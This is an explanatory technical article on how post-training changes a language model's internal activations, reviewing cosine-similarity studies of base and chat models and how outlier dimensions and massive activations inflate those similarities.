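# How much fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representations

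## Base models, chat models and the vectors being compared

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or a list of similar questions. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model (many developers say "instruct" model), which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers can feed the same sentence to both models and compare the vectors that each computes internally. Those vectors often look almost alike, although the two models behave very differently. The similarity matters in practice because many tools for inspecting a model work on those vectors,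 and people would like to build such a tool on the base model and keep using it after post-training.

### What post-training does

Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes pretraining as minimising the cross-entropy loss on a large corpus, and instruction tuning as further adjusting the same parameters.

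Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and keep training on next-token prediction, but count only the errors on the response. For an instruction $I$ and a completion $C$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the completion, as in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(c_t \mid I, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

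Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts mathematics problems or coding tasks and a program checks each attempt, so the method doesn't need a judge of quality. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

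Published comparisons differ in how many of these stages the chat model went through. For example, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it, one with SFT alone and one with the full post-training sequence.

### The residual stream

Current language models are nearly all transformers, stacks of layers in which every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

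$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the activation, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention and MLP outputs at that layer are $a_i^l$ and $m_i^l$. The starting value $h_i^0$ is the embedding, a learned vector for the token itself. Activations have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. By the equation, the chat model's activation minus the base model's at layer $l$ is the difference in embeddings plus the differences in the outputs of all the layers up to $l$. Small changes can therefore add up or cancel out with depth.

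### Probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activation. Its builder freezes the language model, collects activations for labelled examples and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h_i^l + b)$$

gives the probability that the property holds, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the component of the activation along $w$ affects the answer.

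A concept direction is often cheaper to get. One averages the activations over examples that have the property, averages them again over examples that lack it, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

Du and colleagues use this method to find a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as sentences that say which country a city is in. The vector $v$ can differ from the $w$ of a probe trained on the same data, because $w$ also depends on how the examples scatter around their averages.

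The sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h_i^l \approx b + \sum_j f_j \, u_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0, \text{ mostly } 0$$

Each $u_j$ is a feature, and $f_j$ measures how strongly it is active on this token. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses a dictionary with 8 or 32 times as many features as its input has coordinates, and every $u_j$ has length 1. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_j$, and the penalty on the sum keeps most features inactive. People then label features by looking at the texts that activate them.

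### Why the two models share axes

All of these tools consist of fixed vectors, so moving one to another model relies on each coordinate meaning the same thing in both, which is generally not the case. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. There is no reason to expect two training runs from different random starting weights to settle on the same rotation.

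McCann tested this on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. An SAE from one copy did worse on another copy's activations than a constant guess at their mean. Fitting a single rotation between the two sets of activations brought the reconstruction to within 0.025 of its original quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a single-author preprint on very small models, but the failure is about what the symmetry argument predicts. (The symmetry is not perfect in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates do acquire special significance, and provisionally blame Adam, the usual training algorithm.)

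A chat model mostly avoids this problem because its training starts from the base model's weights. Fine-tuning also takes small steps. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts typical fine-tuning learning rates at one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. Rotating the whole representation space would require coordinated changes to every matrix, which the post-training loss does not reward. Researchers therefore compare coordinate 17 of the base model with coordinate 17 of the chat model and expect the comparison to be meaningful.

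This is expected but not proven. McCann also reports that the rotation account holds between checkpoints of a single training run, which suggests that models with a common starting point may still end up with different axes after enough training. One can check a given pair by fitting a rotation between the two models. If the axes have not changed, the fitted matrix is close to the identity. A random rotation in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2d}$ away from the identity, or 32 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m.

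### Where the claim of small change came from

The idea that fine-tuning barely alters a model's internals predates chat models and goes back to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in masked words instead of continuing a text, and practitioners fine-tuned it on one labelled task at a time. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), compared BERT's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed most for nearly every task.

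Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on grammatical parsing, on reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. To compare representations, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens in the original and fine-tuned models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. For the sentence-inference task, the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84. Parsing changed more of the network, from layers 4 and 5 onwards. Representations of text resembling the fine-tuning data changed much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Probes for parts of speech, entity types and other linguistic properties mostly scored 0.5 to 2 points lower after fine-tuning, and the paper concluded that fine-tuning was "a conservative process".

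The word "slightly" comes from Zhou and Srikumar's *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021). They put it in quotation marks and called the statement informal. They measured the distances between clusters of same-label examples and found that, in the higher layers, the distances before and after fine-tuning correlated at more than 0.5. This is a weak threshold, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. In the same paper, fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which groups all prepositions together, lowered the accuracy of a newly trained classifier for the functions of prepositions from 87.75% to 83.24%.

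*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) extended the layer-by-layer comparison to GPT-2, which predicts the next token as today's chat models do, and again found that fine-tuning affected the later layers more. But each model was still fine-tuned for one narrow task.

Comparisons with actual chat models began at about the same time. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) examined attention in the base model LLaMA and in Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on it. Attention changed in all three when an instruction preceded the sentence, but the effect weakened in LLaMA's deeper layers, and instruction tuning strengthened it there. Jain and colleagues, working mostly with small synthetic tasks, proposed that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities that remain in the model.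 According to Du and colleagues, two studies in 2024 compared base and chat models more directly: Panickssery and colleagues found that base and chat versions of Llama 2 had similar steering vectors (vectors added to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction), and Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs from a base model could reconstruct its chat model's activations.

Wu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that they found instruction tuning adjusts attention heads and rotates the representations in the MLP layers towards user-oriented tasks, and it describes this change as deep. The two sets of findings don't have to conflict, because they concern different properties of the model.

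### Four meanings of "changed only slightly"

In its plainest sense, the phrase means that the angle between the base vector and the chat vector is small for the same token at the same layer. We can infer little from this about how different inputs relate to one another. Suppose every activation is the sum of a component of length 100 shared by all inputs and a perpendicular component of length 1 that depends on the text. Fine-tuning could replace the text-dependent component with any other perpendicular vector of length 1, and the cosine similarity would never drop below 0.9998. Real models can come close to this case because a few coordinates carry massive activations, which are values far larger than all the rest.

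Another way to compare the models is to check whether inputs keep their relative arrangement, so that sentences close together in the base model stay close together in the chat model. Merchant's correlations and Zhou and Srikumar's cluster distances both address this. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that base and instruction-tuned models were alike on web text but much less alike in the later layers on instruction prompts. Even a perfectly preserved arrangement would not guarantee that the same features are active. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between inputs, yet McCann's SAEs failed completely on rotated activations. A feature that fires on one input in ten thousand could also disappear with little effect on the overall arrangement.

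Matching features don't show that two models use the same internal mechanism, because different attention heads could have written those features to the residual stream, and later layers could have stopped using them. To study mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the activations. Du and colleagues ran the model on a false statement, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement, and recorded how far the output moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the information that determines the answer is located. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and fully post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. But when the researchers copied activations between models, base activations nearly always worked in the chat model while chat activations often failed in the base model, so post-training had changed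 some of the content at those locations.

A fifth question, which matters for reusing a probe, is whether fine-tuning kept the particular direction $w$ that the probe learned. Answering the other four doesn't settle it. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) ran an early test in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They trained probes on the original BERT to recognise 34 semantic classes of words, such as food or organisation, then fine-tuned the model on part-of-speech tagging and applied the same probes unchanged. At layer 11, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.735, so most of the information was still there, but the old probes could no longer detect it.

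Their probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so the numbers do not apply directly to linear probes. A score near zero could arise because the relevant directions turned or because the activations as a whole shifted past the probes' thresholds, and the numbers do not show which. Part-of-speech tagging is also a severe case, because it trains on the vector of every word. The old probes' scores fell less when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentiment or paraphrase detection, where the training objective uses only one summary token.

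## Cosine similarity between base and chat activations

Most claims that a chat model's activations resemble those of its base model rest on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Several published averages for fine-tuned models are above 0.95. Even at 0.95, the distance between two vectors of equal length is almost a third of that length.

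### How the measurement works

The researcher picks a set of texts and converts each one to tokens once, so that both models receive the same sequence. Chat models normally receive input in a template that puts special markers around the user's message, while base models have no template. If each model received its own format, the comparison would mix the effect of different text with the effect of post-training.

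Both models then read the text without generating anything. At one chosen layer, the researcher saves the activation at every token position in each model, pairs the two activations for the same position and computes their cosine. The last step is to average the cosines over the positions in a text and then over the texts:

$$\text{sim}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{p=1}^{T_j}\frac{h^{\text{base}}_{l,j,p}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}_{l,j,p}}{\|h^{\text{base}}_{l,j,p}\|\;\|h^{\text{chat}}_{l,j,p}\|}$$

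Here $l$ is the layer, $N$ is the number of texts, $T_j$ is the number of tokens in text $j$, and $p$ is the position. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses the same formula to compare a model before and after a round of fine-tuning, rather than base and chat models. Running one unmodified model through both halves of the software is a simple check, and should give 1 at every layer.

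Some papers average activations before taking the cosine. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned with SFT alone, using Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2 from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged all the activations in a text into one vector per model, then took the cosine between the base and SFT vectors.

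Comparing averaged activations can hide a lot of change, because it detects only the part that is consistent across the text. Suppose post-training moves each activation by 28% of its length, but in an unrelated direction at each of 100 positions. Averaging mostly cancels these movements, shrinking them by a factor of about 10 (the square root of 100). If the base activations point in roughly the same direction, the cosine between the two averages will be about 0.9996, although the cosine at each token is about 0.96.

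Averaging activations over tokens before taking the cosine makes the result far more sensitive to the first token, whose activation can be so large that it dominates the average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this in comparisons between words. Its early tests averaged over all tokens and gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The researchers then left out the first position. A huge first activation affects the per-token formula less, because each position contributes one cosine regardless of the length of its vector.

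### Turning a cosine into a distance

For two vectors $a$ and $b$ that both have length $r$, the squared distance between them is $2r^2 - 2r^2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. As a fraction of their length, the gap is therefore

$$\frac{\|a-b\|}{r} = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

| Cosine | Angle | Gap as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
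| 0.96 | 16.3° | 28% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 45% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 100% |

Because of the square root, the same drop in cosine similarity widens the gap more near 1 than at lower values. A drop from 1 to 0.99 opens a gap of 14%, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 widens it by only about 2 percentage points.

If a chat vector has length 1 and its cosine similarity with the base vector is 0.96, it has a component of length 0.96 along the base vector and a component of length 0.28 perpendicular to it, because $0.96^2 + 0.28^2 = 1$. If a concept, such as whether a statement is true, shifts an activation by 5% of its length, the perpendicular component is more than five times as long as that shift. A cosine of 0.96 is therefore compatible with post-training having erased the concept, reversed it or left it unchanged.

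Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length. If the chat vector is 20% longer than the base vector at the same angle, the gap between them grows from 28% to 37% of the base vector's length. Changing the chat vector's length can't bring the gap below 28%, because the component of the base vector perpendicular to the chat vector would remain.

### Four further fine-tunings of Gemma 3 1B

Chopra studied Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers and 1,152 coordinates per activation. Chopra trained four copies, each on one task, and updated all the weights. Three copies were trained on 2,000 examples each, one on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and one on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, to teach refusals. The fourth was trained on only 50 examples of calling software tools in a fixed format. Chopra measured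 activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 on 100 held-out texts per task, or 13 for tool calling.

The average cosine ranged from 0.960 to 0.999. By the conversion above, the gaps range from about 28% down to 4% of an activation's length. The lowest cosine came from the MultiNLI copy at layer 22, where it was 0.971 after 400 training examples and 0.960 after all 2,000. The corresponding gaps are 24% and 28%, so most of the movement happened in the first fifth of training. The cosine was still falling slightly at the end, and the experiment doesn't show where it would have settled.

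Chopra's cosines compare Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, with the same model after a short, narrow round of SFT. Chopra calls the starting point a base model, but the cosines don't measure the change from a base model to a released chat model, which usually involves several stages of training on far more data. The held-out texts came from the same tasks as the training examples, which should make the measured change larger, because Merchant and colleagues found in BERT that the representations of such texts change more than those of ordinary prose. A single-author preprint on one small model is weak evidence for a general rule, and Chopra used the high cosines mainly to contrast them with much larger changes in SAE features.

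### The share of tokens that differ strongly

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies six real base–chat pairs, covering two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers ran both models in each pair on the same 10 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. They saved activations at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth and counted the tokens for which the cosine similarity between base and chat activations fell below 0.9.

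The median across the six pairs was 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. In a 200-token passage, that is about 25 to 34 tokens where the two activations differ by at least 45% of their length, assuming equal lengths. The text also favoured a high score, since neither model needed a chat template and *Layers at Similar Depths* found base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B most alike on ordinary text.

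An average cosine can easily hide variation between tokens. If 85% of tokens have a cosine of 0.99 and the other 15% have 0.80, the average is 0.96, the same as if every token had 0.96. In the first case, most activations have moved by 14% of their length and the rest by 63%. In the second, all of them have moved by 28%. Putting the average cosine into the distance formula gives the root-mean-square distance over the tokens, which is 28% in both cases.

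The average limits how many tokens can have changed strongly. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, each token below 0.9 pulls the average down from 1 by more than 0.1 divided by the number of tokens. An average of 0.96 therefore allows just under 40% of tokens to lie below 0.9, and if 15% do, the average can still be nearly 0.985. The shares that Galichin and colleagues found are compatible with averages high enough that people would describe the activations as almost identical.

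Galichin and colleagues made their count in response to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* took the successful reuse of base-model SAEs on chat models as a sign that the two residual streams were "very similar". Galichin and colleagues considered that explanation incomplete, because base SAEs still worked on the tokens whose activations differed strongly.

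The medians don't show whether the share of such tokens differs greatly between pairs, and the paper doesn't describe which tokens they were. If the 15% were mostly punctuation, they might have little effect on a probe for truthfulness, but they would matter a great deal if they were the words that carry a sentence's meaning.

### Other measurements

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found much lower cosines in a small study of reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained from it by reinforcement learning on math problems. Nabi ran both models on 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual, and compared their activations at the last token of the prompt. The average cosine was 0.987 at layer 1 and 0.489 at layer 28, the final layer, where the difference between the two models' activations is about as long as the activation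 itself. The average over all 28 layers was about 0.76.

The comparison used only one position per question, a narrower sample than every token in a text. That position was the last in the prompt, where the model prepares the start of its answer, so post-training could plausibly have a large effect there. Software differences could also contribute to the gap, because the starting model ran in a custom implementation. Nabi calls that model "base" but does not make clear whether it had received only pretraining, and knows little about how the other checkpoint was trained. The result shows that similarity does not always stay high after reinforcement learning, but one outside checkpoint is not enough to estimate how often it drops.

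An older pair of results shows how much the similarity depends on the choice of models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 project for a BlueDot Impact course, compared Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics and found an average cosine similarity of 0.965. For the first-generation Gemma 2B and a model fine-tuned on Python code, the average was 0.669. The Python model was trained from Gemma's chat version, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of chat tuning from that of training on code. The low value might also reflect some difference in how Google produced the released base and chat models.

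The same project plotted the cosines by token position. In both pairs of models, the first token scored close to 1, and the values settled at a lower level within a few tokens. Short texts can therefore score higher on average than long ones in the same pair, because the first few positions make up more of the average.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models can play, reported similarities at the other extreme. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 27B over responses it had written, then averaged the base version's activations over the same responses. For every role, the two averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Because each vector is an average over many tokens, this figure is not comparable with the per-token values.

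The paper also compares the three directions along which the role vectors vary most, computed separately in each model. Their cosines are 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. At a cosine of 0.83, two vectors of equal length differ by 58% of that length. Some of that difference could arise without much change in the role vectors, since directions with similar amounts of variation can mix with each other. But the contrast with 0.99 would be expected if all the roles share a large common component that post-training leaves alone. Directions for a single concept can match even less well. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports same-layer cosines of 0.17 to 0.55 between base and chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

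| Source | Models compared | Layer and position | Text | Cosine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B chat model, before and after further SFT | Layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26; all tokens | Held-out examples of each task | 0.960–0.999 | 4–28% |
| Galichin and colleagues | Six base–chat pairs from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | About 35%, 55% and 75% of depth; all tokens | SlimPajama | Below 0.9 for 13.0%, 17.1% and 12.7% of tokens | Over 45% on those tokens |
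| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning | Layers 1 and 28 of 28; last prompt token | 400 mathematical and factual questions | 0.987 and 0.489 | 16% and 101% |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Gemma 2 27B, base and chat | Average over each role's responses | Responses by the chat model | Above 0.99 | Under 14% |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* | Mistral-7B and a mathematics fine-tune | Layer 8; all tokens | Training text of the SAE | 0.965 | 27% |
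| The same project | Gemma 2B and a Python fine-tune of its chat version | Layer 6; all tokens | Training text of the SAE | 0.669 | 81% |

The gaps in the table are calculated for vectors of equal length. The rows differ in position, text and averaging method as well as in training, so they can't be used to rank kinds of training by how much they change a model.

### What counts as a high value

Whether 0.96 is high depends on what it is compared with. Two random vectors with 1,152 coordinates, the size of Gemma 3 1B's activations, typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.96 is far higher, which confirms that fine-tuning has not rearranged the model's coordinate axes.

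But activations from a single model don't behave like random vectors. In a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on insecure code, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the angles of activations at the last prompt token varied very little across prompts, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.99. That range overlaps most of Chopra's. The two papers used different layers, positions and fine-tuning, so subtracting one result from the other would not be valid. Still, a cosine of 0.96 for the same text in two versions of a model means little if two different texts in one version can have a cosine just as high.

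*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) made a similar comparison between neighbouring layers of the same model. In several Llama and Qwen models, the cosine between the layers' activations was often close to 1, even though each layer does some work on the text. The paper attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's activations to crowd into a narrow range of directions instead of spreading evenly through the space.

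The cosine between base and chat activations is much easier to interpret alongside the cosine between unrelated texts in the base model, computed at the same layer and with the same averaging. A base–chat cosine of 0.96 on the same text is strong evidence that the model still represents each text in much the same way if unrelated texts score 0.50, but hardly any evidence if they score 0.97.

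## How outlier dimensions and massive activations raise the similarity

In the same model, the activations for two unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more if they share a large component that depends little on the text. In many transformers, most of that component is in a few coordinates whose values are tens to thousands of times larger than the rest. If post-training doesn't change those values, the cosine similarity between the base and chat models' activations stays high even when the other coordinates change a lot.

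### Two kinds of extreme value

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values have a far larger average or spread than those of other coordinates across most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in one coordinate at one token position, very often the first token of the text. People often confuse the two because both put very large numbers in a few coordinates. An outlier dimension can raise the cosine at nearly every token, while a massive activation raises it at a single token, which has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the average over a 1,000-token text.

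In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked whether outlier dimensions and massive activations occur in the same coordinates in Llama 2. They count a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. They identified outlier dimensions with an earlier rule from Dettmers and colleagues, under which a coordinate qualifies if it has values above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. Ten coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model qualified. None of them was among the two coordinates where each model's massive activations occur.

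### How one shared coordinate raises a cosine

Suppose that the base and chat activations for a token both have the value $M$ in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates form a vector of length $S$ in each model, and the cosine between those two vectors is $r$. The dot product of the full activations is $M^2 + rS^2$, and each has length $\sqrt{M^2+S^2}$, so

$$\cos = \frac{M^2 + rS^2}{M^2 + S^2}$$

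A model with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1 has $S = 64$. With $M = 300$ and $r = 0$, the cosine is 90,000 / 94,096, or 0.956. The two activations match in only one coordinate, yet their cosine is about as high as several of the published figures.

*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves for image models that the cosine similarity tends to 1 as the shared coordinate grows. The paper uses this to explain why tokens with extreme values are similar across unrelated images, while ordinary tokens are not.

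To work backwards from a published cosine, let $f = M^2/(M^2+S^2)$ be the fraction of the squared length that the shared coordinate holds. Then

$$r = 1 - \frac{1-\cos}{1-f}$$

The formula also works when the shared part covers several coordinates or lies along any other fixed direction.

| Fraction of squared length in the shared part | $r$ if the cosine is 0.999 | $r$ if it is 0.99 | $r$ if it is 0.96 |
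|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The inflation is mild until the shared part holds most of the squared length, and then it grows quickly. When the shared part holds half of the squared length ($f = 0.5$), a cosine of 0.96 means the rest of the activation has a cosine of 0.92.

Sun and colleagues' figures can be used to roughly estimate $f$ for Llama 2 7B. Ten outlier dimensions with a value of exactly 6 would add 360 to the squared length. If the other 4,086 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.2, they add about the same amount, which puts $f$ near 0.5. The true value could be much lower, because the rule requires a value above 6 at only 6% of tokens, or much higher, because some outlier dimensions may be much larger than 6. Their values could also differ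 between the base and chat models.

### Measurements in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much single coordinates contribute to cosine similarity in four models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), and XLNet (which learns to predict tokens in varying orders). Each model has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The experiment compared pairs of tokens within one model, not a base model with a chat model.

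They took 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and averaged the cosines. This average is a standard measure of anisotropy, and evenly spread activations would score close to 0. A cosine is a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

so the average of the $i$-th term is the contribution of coordinate $i$. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each transformer, with word2vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, for comparison.

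| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

In XLNet's final layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity in each layer, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Those few coordinates had caused most of the apparent crowding of activations into a narrow cone.

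Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the later layers, outlier coordinates largely determined which pairs of tokens looked similar, as well as how similar the average pair looked. They correlated the cosines of the full activations with the cosines after removing the top coordinates. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in XLNet's final layer, and 4.6% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. If the outlier coordinates had the same large value on every token, they would push all cosines towards 1, but the remaining differences between pairs would still reflect the other coordinates.

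They also tested whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine strongly affect the model's predictions. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. So when two models are compared, a high cosine in the late layers can come from coordinates that have little effect on the predicted next token.

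Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates "rogue dimensions", a term that covers both outlier dimensions and massive activations. Many of them took special values at full stops or at the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere in the text. Part of what the paper measured was therefore closer to massive activations, although the other tokens were also far from perpendicular.

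### How a few tokens can dominate a measurement

Massive activations matter most for measures that give longer vectors more weight. For example, if the first activation in a 1,000-token text has length 2,000 and the other 999 have length 64, the first contributes 4.00 million to the total squared length and the rest together contribute 4.09 million. One token then accounts for 49% of the total.

Suppose the first token has a base–chat cosine of 1 and every other token has 0.90. The plain average over tokens is 0.9001. Joining all of a text's activations into one long vector per model and taking the cosine between the two vectors gives 0.949 instead, because this weights each token by its squared length. Mean squared error and the percentage of variance explained also depend on squared lengths, so a single token can dominate them too.

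Massive activations can be larger in Llama 2 7B than in this example. Sun and colleagues list four for one short input, and the squares of these activations sum to about 10.1 million. If ordinary tokens each have a squared length of around 720, as in the estimate above, a thousand of them add up to 0.72 million. The massive activations would then make up about 93% of the total.

The first token distorts comparisons of averaged activations most in short texts. In a text of 20 tokens, a first activation of length 2,000 contributes a component of length 100 to the average. The other 19 activations together contribute at most 61, or about 14 if they point in unrelated directions. In that case, two averages that share only the first token's contribution have a cosine of 0.98. This effect could affect Zhao, Gong and colleagues' comparison of averaged vectors in Mistral-7B, since Sun and colleagues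 found massive activations in that model at the first token, at punctuation and at some common words.

The effect also depends on which layer is compared. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last layers, so a comparison in the middle of the network includes them at full size.

### Why post-training tends to preserve massive activations

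Massive activations hardly depend on the text, but models perform much worse without them. In Llama 2 7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. In the 13B model, the largest had a magnitude of 1,278 and a standard deviation of only 15. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the 7B model's average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes/no tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its error in predicting ordinary text became infinite. Replacing the values with their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%.

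Massive activations seem to act as a fixed offset for attention. Later tokens direct most of their attention to the tokens that have these activations, which adds nearly the same update whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with separate learned vectors to supply this offset, and it developed no massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different redesign in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, reserving a protected channel in the residual stream for the answer. The massive activation reappeared inside that channel at the first token.

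This is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that models hardly relied on the coordinates that dominated the cosine. They tested only the last four layers, where attention may no longer depend much on the offset. In Sun and colleagues' test, nearly the whole network ran without it.

Removing these values would break the model, so minimizing the training loss strongly favors keeping them. Sun and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models and found that the massive activations kept largely the same values and positions. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where massive activations disappeared from the newline token after instruction tuning. They compared the models visually on a few short inputs and left a proper study of instruction tuning for later.

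Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, extended the survey to recent models. They ran 24 checkpoints from eight families on 5,000 texts, averaging about 3,900 tokens each, and recorded the largest value anywhere in each network. They report that 20 of the 24 meet Sun and colleagues' criterion, with the median taken within a single token. Two of those 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, look doubtful because their listed peaks are only about 59 and 742 times the median of the same token. These models could meet the criterion only at another token.

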